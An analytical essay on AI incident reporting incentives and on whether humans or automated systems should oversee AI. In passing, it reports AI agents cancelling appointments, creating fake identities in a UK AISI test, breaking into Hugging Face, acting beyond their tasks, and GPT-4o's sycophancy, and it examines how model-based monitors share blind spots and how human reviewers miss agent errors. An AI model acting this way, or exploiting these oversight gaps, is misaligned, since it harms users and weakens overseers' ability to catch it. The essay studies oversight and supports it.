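A patient whose scan has disappeared from the calendar needs to know the same day, even if the root cause hasn't been found. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

Someone then has to decide when the agent may run again. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that federal guidance recommends that executives be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they know the relevant risks before they decide. This makes it harder for a company to blame an engineer who restarted a system under pressure to meet a deadline.

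Checking the repair is the easiest step to neglect. The guidance asks developers to verify containment, but a developer that misunderstood the cause may test for the wrong thing. If the hospital's vendor only reworded the instruction, it might confirm that the agent no longer cancels appointments when told to shorten the list, but miss that the agent still cancels them when told to reduce overtime. An outside tester who tried other instructions would be more likely to notice.

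Other developers also need to hear about the fault. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies use it. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover a lesson about cancelled appointments.

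Public databases of AI incidents cover a wider range of cases, but Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that they lack the specialist investigators that aviation's records rely on. A database entry may therefore show that something went wrong without establishing why.

### A model of why companies stay silent

None of this can start if the company keeps quiet. Let *R* be what it costs a company to report an incident, including lawyers, bad publicity and any claims that follow. If the company conceals the incident and somebody discovers it, the company pays *R* anyway, plus a penalty *S* for the concealment. If the chance of discovery is *p*, concealment costs *p*(*R* + *S*) on average. A company that counts only these costs will report when

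*R* < *p*(*R* + *S*).

Suppose *R* is $10 million, *S* is $40 million and *p* is 0.1. Concealment then costs $5 million on average, so the company hides the incident. If *p* rises to 0.25, concealment costs $12.5 million and the company reports. It also reports if *p* stays at 0.1 but *R* falls to $4 million, because concealment then costs $4.4 million.

Raising the penalty alone is much less effective. At a 10% chance of discovery, *S* would have to exceed $90 million before the company reported, and at a 1% chance, $990 million. New York and Illinois set a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. If that were the only penalty for concealment, a company for which reporting would cost $10 million would report only if the chance of discovery were above 91%.

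The model leaves out conscience and loyalty. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but an employee who disagrees with the decision may go to the press. Finally, it assumes that the company knows about the incident, but a company can avoid the decision by not looking for incidents.

### Aviation

When only one pilot notices a near miss, the chance that anyone else will discover it is close to zero, so no realistic penalty for staying silent will produce a report. Reporting has to have almost no downside or bring some benefit, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) offers both. NASA runs it for the FAA, and pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. Pilots also have a reason to file, because one who breaks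 a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

An incident is more likely to be discovered when more than one source can report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, so someone else may report a bird strike that the pilot does not.

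Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined the railways' version of ASRS, also run by NASA, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted host don't guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join readily, because the companies compete fiercely and guard their technical information. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A closer imitation of ASRS would protect the individual engineer who reports a near miss, whereas most proposals for AI would protect the company.

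The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents that are usually impossible to hide. It can't fine anyone or order a repair, and companies help establish the facts partly because taking part gives them access to information. Federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. The board has issued more than 14,000 safety recommendations since 1967. The transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, but can reject them. No AI regulator has an equivalent follow-up procedure for incidents.

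### Hospitals and data breaches

The model leaves out people who don't realise that they should report an event. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. For about 62% of all events, staff hadn't thought that they needed to report. A higher penalty for concealment would do little to change this, because these staff didn't know that they had anything to conceal. An engineer at an AI company might likewise mistake an agent's unauthorised action for an ordinary bug.

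Wei and Heim report that people still fear identification and reprisal even in anonymous reporting systems. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Most of the events a hospital could learn from are therefore ones that staff can easily keep to themselves.

Mandatory reporting can still change how companies behave. After American states began to require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, but fewer complaints don't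 prove that companies became more careful.

### Cruise's incomplete report

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, originally within one day if the crash was serious. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its reports to NHTSA.

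Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The payments totalled about $2.1 million, although NHTSA had warned in its reporting order of penalties above $100 million. The other consequences were much larger. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The crash and the cost of the business also contributed, so it isn't possible to say how much of the loss came from the omission.

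A company following the model would have told NHTSA everything, because the car had recorded the crash and several agencies were investigating, so discovery was almost certain. A law firm hired by Cruise to examine its conduct blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. It also found that executives had fixated on correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first impact. People in that state of mind may not respond to a larger fine. A rule that gave NHTSA the full recording automatically would have worked better, because the omission would have been obvious at once.

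### The White House's two positions

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic revealed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure. It added that companies must remedy any harm and that it wouldn't tolerate delays. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that the task force didn't specify the consequences of noncompliance. In terms of the model, the White House threatened a larger *S* without saying how large or which law would support it.

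The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, held the same day.

By its meeting on 12 November, the task force was trying to lower *R*. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an unnamed official who described the private meeting. The task force reportedly told agencies that their standards for punishing companies over cyber incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information. It asked the agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months or longer. The article calls this a reversal of the October threat.

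It isn't clear who would benefit from the proposal. 金融界 describes relief for AI developers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, with at least 12 months of flexibility for those that voluntarily report in good faith. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says officials discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), reads the proposal as encouraging regulators not to punish AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

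In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, the narrow version would protect Hugging Face and the wide one would also protect OpenAI. Protecting a company that someone else's agent has attacked is easy to justify, as long as it took reasonable care of its customers' data, but protecting the company whose agent carried out the attack needs a much stronger argument. The need to protect attacked companies is also pressing, because the American law behind the sharing of cyber-threat information is due to expire in December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

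### Should reporters get a safe harbour?

The best argument for protecting companies that report their own incidents is that victims can't claim compensation for harm they never discover. A company that can safely admit a mistake gives victims, regulators and competitors information they would otherwise lack. This matters most for near misses, where nobody is owed compensation and the chance of discovery is low. The public also loses little by protecting a company that would otherwise have hidden the incident, since no regulator would have punished it.

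The objection is that part of *R* is money the company should pay. If a negligent developer can escape liability by filing a report, the people it harmed bear the losses, and it has less reason to be careful next time. Courts also uncover evidence that a company would never volunteer.

The two sides' positions are closer if the safe harbour covers only fines and other regulatory penalties. Suppose that the $10 million cost of reporting is $6 million in compensation to victims and $4 million in regulatory penalties. Waiving the penalties reduces *R* to $6 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, concealment costs $4.6 million, so the company still hides the incident. But with the waiver it reports once the chance of discovery passes 13%, rather than 20%. A modest improvement in detection could then be enough to make the company report, and the victims would keep their claims.

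The November proposal seems to be of this limited kind, because it is addressed to regulators, and a patient can still sue a company that an agency declines to punish. The company may worry that its report will become evidence in that lawsuit. Congress could follow the NTSB's example and keep the report itself out of court while leaving logs, emails and witnesses available to victims.

A safe harbour also needs conditions. Without them, a company could wait until a journalist calls, then file a report and be protected. A company should lose the protection if outsiders found the incident first, or if its report was late or left out something important, as Cruise's did. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines the protection with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The safe harbour should probably also exclude gross negligence, although a company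 that fears a dispute over the term may again keep quiet. With these limits, a safe harbour seems worth trying for regulatory penalties and near misses, but not for victims' claims.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI made a similar but more cautious proposal in September, when it recommended piloting safe harbours as one of seven changes to state and EU rules.

| Recommendation | Gap it addresses | How far it would close the gap |
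|---|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | Most duties begin only after serious harm | Mostly, if developers can tell what counts |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Some laws may not cover a model before it is finished or on sale | Almost entirely, since this is a matter of wording |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Developers mostly investigate themselves | Largely, if investigators get access to the model and its logs |
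| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Victims may not know whom to contact | Partly, because people can remove labels from open-weight models |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Evidence may be gone when investigators arrive | Largely, at some cost to privacy |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Reporting can cost more than silence | Partly, because the chance of discovery also matters |
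| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | Nobody has to confirm repairs or warn other developers | Largely, if a regulator has the staff to follow up |

The rules on preserving data and identifying agents should probably come first, because much of the rest depends on them. An investigator can't reconstruct a run without logs, and a safe harbour attracts few reports if developers think nobody will trace an agent back to them. In the model, better identification raises *p*, and when discovery is unlikely, this does more than any fine the states now impose.

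Independent investigation would probably add the most knowledge, but it needs investigators with the right skills. Johnson reports that critics question why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research rather than established cybersecurity firms. Cybersecurity firms know how to secure evidence on a breached server, but many will have little experience of replaying a model's decisions to find out why it acted as it did. Serious cases will probably need both kinds of investigator, and somebody other than the developer should choose and pay them.

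## The argument that oversight needs human judgement

GovAI wants independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" events, and there is no formula for which events qualify. Somebody has to decide. Decisions like this are the basis of the main argument for keeping people in charge of AI oversight, which has three premises:

1. Oversight involves questions that no rule or measurement settles in advance.
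2. Automated systems cannot settle them.
3. People working in institutions can.

If all three are true, oversight will need people no matter how good machines become at testing and monitoring. This argument is about whether overseers must be people, whereas Green argued about which people should oversee algorithms.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update generally did well in automated tests. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April, then withdrew it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

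An outside regulator with the power to block the release would have faced the same questions as OpenAI's managers, including whether flattery is a harm. Users liked the flattery, so it would raise any score based on their approval. But if a model praises someone's plan to stop taking their medication, the praise is dangerous partly because the user enjoys it.

Another question was how much risk to accept. Suppose the update gave 999 users in 1,000 slightly better answers and encouraged a delusion in the other one. More testing could make those figures more precise, but it couldn't show whether the benefit justified the harm.

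The managers also had to decide whether a vague feeling among a few experienced people was sufficient evidence when every measurement pointed the other way. Finally, they had to decide whether something nobody had listed was important. OpenAI had no specific deployment test for sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, testers were told to focus on tone and style, but their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy.

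Some oversight questions seem to have no ready-made answer, though a sceptic could reply that rules can settle them next time. A developer can write a sycophancy test, set a limit and block any update that exceeds it. This improves oversight, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and the next problem that the tests don't cover will be a different one.

The case is more ambiguous about whether people oversee AI better than machines do. Testers noticed the problem, but other people released the update anyway, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' "vibe checks", but managers made that choice. An automated overseer instructed to report anything unusual might also have noticed the flattery.

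Whether automated systems "cannot" settle such questions depends on what "cannot" means. It could mean that they lack the ability, that they have the ability but share the blind spots of the systems they oversee, or that they lack the standing to decide for other people and answer for the result.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. His later book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) contrasts judgement with calculation.

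In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He objects that they ought not to, because even their correct decisions would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) includes the rest of the passage, where Weizenbaum adds that since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Because he limits this second argument to "now", it could stop applying if someone found a way to make computers wise.

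In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes the stronger claim that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to being capable of judgement. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. Computers excel at calculation, which Smith calls reckoning. According to Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Smith thinks a system with judgement must be able to tell the world from its own representation of it, and things must matter to it. A reckoning system could work out how often the triage tool misses an infection, but it would not care about the patient.

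Pamuk finds this standard too demanding, since people often fail to meet it. A capacity for judgement isn't enough to justify keeping people in charge. One would also need to know how often they use it well, and whether their failures or a machine's have worse consequences. Pamuk also notes that definitions of intelligence tend to change once machines satisfy them. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people saw feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but they began to dismiss calculation as mindless after machines took it over.

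AI has solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so it would be rash to base the case for human oversight on what AI can't yet do. But nobody can check whether a risk is worth taking the way a mathematician checks a proof, line by line. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI will learn to notice anomalies and weigh evidence than that it will choose acceptable risks.

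Smith's version of the argument is harder to refute because it concerns what a system cares about rather than what it does. This also makes it of little use to a regulator, who can measure an overseer's mistakes but not its commitment.

### Shared blind spots

Developers often use one language model to check another. Even a very capable checker may miss a fault because it has the same one, so agreement between the two models does not show whether both are right or both are wrong.

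Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two overseers both accept a false claim. Applied to dangerous releases, let *p*₁ be the share that one overseer wrongly passes, *p*₂ the share that the other wrongly passes, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both pass is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

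The term before the plus sign is the overlap expected by chance, and the term after it comes from the overseers' tendency to fail on the same cases. If one overseer passes 10% of dangerous releases and the other passes 5%, then 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent. In the worst case, the first overseer misses everything the second misses, and 5% get past both.

Choosing a checker from a different model family is a natural remedy, but it hardly helped in one experiment. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements from five datasets. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The correlation under the first method was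 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the example above, that difference would reduce the dangerous releases that both overseers pass from about 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving either overseer's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to about 2%, so a more accurate checker can help as much as a less correlated one.

The study also describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks each overseer about a statement and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger than another and whether it is smaller. An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one. But the check can't catch an overseer that accepts only the false statement, because its answers are consistent. The check therefore misses the most errors in overseers whose training has made them consistent.

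Shared errors may not go away as models improve. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

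All this supports having an overseer that fails in different ways, but that overseer doesn't have to be a person. In UK AISI's July test, for instance, the alert came from ordinary security monitoring, which doesn't depend on a language model's view of its own conduct. People can also share blind spots, especially if they trained at the same companies or read the machine's summary before forming a view. The GPT-4o testers were useful because they approached the model differently from the tests, not simply because they were human.

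### Standing to decide

Some decisions may belong to people even if a machine would decide better. Pamuk, drawing on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, suggests that purely technical decisions need only reckoning, while political ones need judgement. How often the triage tool misses an infection is a technical question, but how many missed infections a health service should tolerate for shorter queues is a political one, because the people affected may disagree about the trade-off.

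Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a reason not to give such decisions to machines. They argue that those who judge should be liable to be judged, which they call role-reversibility. They say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A human juror can look at a defendant and think "there but for the grace of God", so they see a jury's verdict as a form of self-rule.

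In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that being able to change places makes mercy possible, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. They intend the argument to hold even if machines outperform people on every measure of results.

Their main example is the criminal trial, which is an imperfect comparison because an AI regulator judges a product, and the party that wins or loses is usually a company. But patients have to live with the decision, and a member of the regulator's panel could become a patient. If role-reversibility is what counts, the panel should include people who rely on public emergency departments, because specialists who would never use one partly share a machine's inability to trade places with the patients.

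In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, if its purpose is to make judges careful and fair, an AI judge that is careful and fair for other reasons may be good enough. This reply won't satisfy anyone who values self-rule for its own sake, and evidence about the quality of decisions can't settle that disagreement.

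Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, leave more room for machines. They started from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted "meaningful human control" but policymakers had no detailed theory of what it was. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the relevant facts.
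- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that either condition is met, since the person may just press a button when a light comes on. Conversely, a highly autonomous system can be under human control without anyone approving each action. But the same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. AI oversight has a similar gap if only the developer understands a model and only the regulator answers for approving it.

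On this account, people can authorise a machine to decide and remain responsible. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A legislature could likewise make an automated overseer's decisions binding, name an official who answers for them and give people a right of appeal. This would largely answer a worry Weizenbaum expressed in 1972, that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". But the arrangement would work only if the official understood the overseer well enough to know when to overrule it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could still object, because no law can make the machine vulnerable to its own decisions.

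Of the three objections, therefore, only lack of standing could still apply to a perfect machine. But unless one accepts role-reversibility, this objection supports keeping a competent person accountable for the whole system rather than having people decide every case.

### An overseer that always agrees with the panel

Suppose a medical regulator has the best possible human panel to approve triage tools. An automated overseer has reached the same decision as the panel in all 400 past cases, in minutes rather than weeks. The regulator proposes to dissolve the panel.

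Pamuk accepts that removing people could improve some decisions, even ones that appear to require judgement. But even if only results count, a record of 400 agreements in a row is weaker evidence for removing people than it looks. Like a clean red-team run, it doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. The tool and the reviewer could still disagree in up to about 0.75% of cases, and that limit holds only if future tools resemble past ones.

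The overseer may also have agreed with the panel for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The overseer might have learned that established vendors submit long safety files and usually win approval. To find out, the regulator could take an approved file, change the results to show the tool underrating chest pain in women, and see whether the overseer refuses it. It could then shorten the original file without changing any results and check that the overseer still approves it.

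Suppose the overseer passes these tests as well. Smith could say that the regulator would replace people who care about patients with a system that doesn't. A patient might reasonably answer that the right decision matters more. Weizenbaum would object to the basis of the decisions, even if every one was correct. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also don't think matching the panel's decisions is enough. If the panel had been lenient with a small vendor that broke a filing rule by honest mistake, the overseer would have reached the same result, but it would not have shown mercy.

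Research on shared errors raises a different concern. Because the overseer has never disagreed with the panel, it would have been useless as a second check, and it may repeat the panel's mistakes if it replaces the panel. The danger grows if other regulators adopt it, because they will all approve any faulty tool it misses, whereas separate panels would probably make different mistakes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept the change as long as somebody still understood the overseer and answered for it, but that may become difficult. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep the competence to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. After ten years without a panel, the responsible official might have nobody to ask whether a decision was sound, and nobody could repeat the comparison with expert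 judgement that had justified the change.

This seems the best practical reason to keep the panel, and it applies even if only results matter. The panel could decide a random tenth of the cases without seeing the overseer's decisions, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a random share of the auditors' readings. The members would stay in practice, and the regulator would have a chance to notice if the overseer started making bad decisions.

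### Institutions built on distrust

Real panels are worse than the one in the thought experiment, so it isn't obvious that people in institutions can settle these questions well. Experts disagree about AI risk, and two competent panels could reach opposite decisions about the same model. More evidence can narrow disagreements about facts, but when people differ over how much risk is worth taking, a vote can't establish who is right. People have reason to accept the result only if the procedure was fair and they can challenge it.

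Companies can also capture a panel, as the FAA's deference to Boeing suggests. The discretion that lets a panel respond to an unusual case also lets it treat similar cases differently, perhaps because of favouritism or because one member was away. Machines can be inconsistent too, since a language model can answer the same question in different ways. But a regulator can test a machine on thousands of pairs of similar cases, too many for any panel to work through.

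Pamuk wrote in 2023 that AI did not seem "willfully subversive, cruel, manipulative, or self-interested (for now)", which would give it an advantage over some officials. The qualifier "for now" was sensible, given that an agent created fake identities in UK AISI's July test.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are unreliable and proposes to design institutions around that fact. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies create trust by building in distrust, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux separates overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect, such as the triage nurse, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor. Both may lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux's six principles are mainly for public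 institutions, and the regulator could apply them to its panel like this:

| Principle | What the regulator could do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether the panel actually catches faults | It is easier to agree on a benchmark for deaths than for fairness |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate members after a fixed term | Members may leave just as they become good at the work |
| Collective decisions | Have several people with different backgrounds decide | Groups can polarise or amplify a member's error |
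| Limited competence of institutions | Have another skilled body check the panel's work | It is hard to justify moving powers to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Allow appeals, and perhaps claims for negligence | People need to know the reasons before they can challenge them |
| Transparency | Publish the panel's methods, test results and use of AI | Laypeople have to be able to understand what it publishes |

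The EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux argues that two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, so adding people with the same blind spots helps no more than adding similar models.

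Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence, which rotation could even reduce. Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could work. Given Gujarat's experience, though, the providers should compete for a public body's business rather than a developer's.

The way people use automated advice also warrants distrust. The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's outputs. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If an automated overseer advises the panel, members could record their own views before seeing its recommendation, as Green suggests for operators.

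The regulator could apply most of Laux's principles to the automated overseer too, by testing it before relying on it, periodically replacing it with one built differently, and publishing its errors. Accountability is the exception, because although a court could order the regulator to switch the overseer off, only a person or an organisation could compensate the patients.

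## How well people and automated systems perform as overseers

Laux's principles assume that both people and machines will sometimes fail as overseers. To divide oversight between them sensibly, a regulator also needs to know how often each fails and in what kinds of cases.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that people can make when they accept a machine's answer too readily. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a triage nurse sends a heart attack patient back to the waiting room because the tool gave a low score. An error of omission is missing a problem, such as a severe infection, because the tool didn't flag it.

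*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which explained complacency and automation bias by the way people allocate their attention. Someone who has watched a machine get the last 200 cases right may reasonably pay less attention to the next one. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

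The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

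In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they had a language model's answer. Citations supporting the model's answer made physicians more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, even though a citation looks like a way to check an answer. With these citations, physicians who had disagreed with correct advice adopted it 77% of the time, up from 34%, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

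Experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. The pathologists' 7% fits this pattern, though it would still be a serious error rate in a hospital.

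### Combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them on systems that predated generative AI. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations beat the better of the two when that was the person, but fell short of it when it was the AI. This matters for oversight because policies that require it usually assume that a person and a machine together will do better than the machine alone.

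Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by a *g* of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

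Medical trials fit the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In later trials, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors using AI did not necessarily outperform the AI working alone.

So help from a machine usually improves a person's results, but involving a person may make a more accurate machine's results worse. There are good reasons not to apply this directly to oversight. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis tested the AI alone, and their results varied widely. Most experiments also measured average performance on a task, while an overseer's main job is to catch rare and serious failures. A nurse who makes triage slightly less accurate on average could still be worth having if there were evidence that they prevent the worst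 mistakes.

Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. They also improved more on people's unaided performance when the AI explained its answers, although the physicians' experience with citations suggests that an explanation can make a wrong answer harder to reject. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

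### People supervising agents

An AI agent can do hours of work before anyone looks at the result, which leaves its supervisor a lot to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its output, and that supervisors need to be involved while the agent works. Experiments from 2026 suggest that staying involved is also hard.

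Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

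Participants usually didn't know they had missed a defect. In 79% of missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their results halfway through, they fixed more hidden defects (51%, up from 28%), but their confidence barely changed. An institution therefore shouldn't rely on reviewers to flag the cases that need a second look. Time was a better guide, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Programming skill also helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

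Participants' vigilance faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the drop may be less steep than it appears, but it remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the participant had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the participant's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

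- People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
- In another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but people then approved 46% of them.
- A further group set rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and blocked only about 40% of the overreach.

The model detected every case, while people allowed nearly half of them. But the model also referred three of the 11 necessary actions. If it had blocked everything it referred, the assistant could not have done its job, whereas the people in that group completed 97% of the necessary actions. People may also have approved some unrequested actions deliberately. In the same group, 84% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 30% allowed a public post saying they were travelling. Comparisons with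 the group that set rules are weaker because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.

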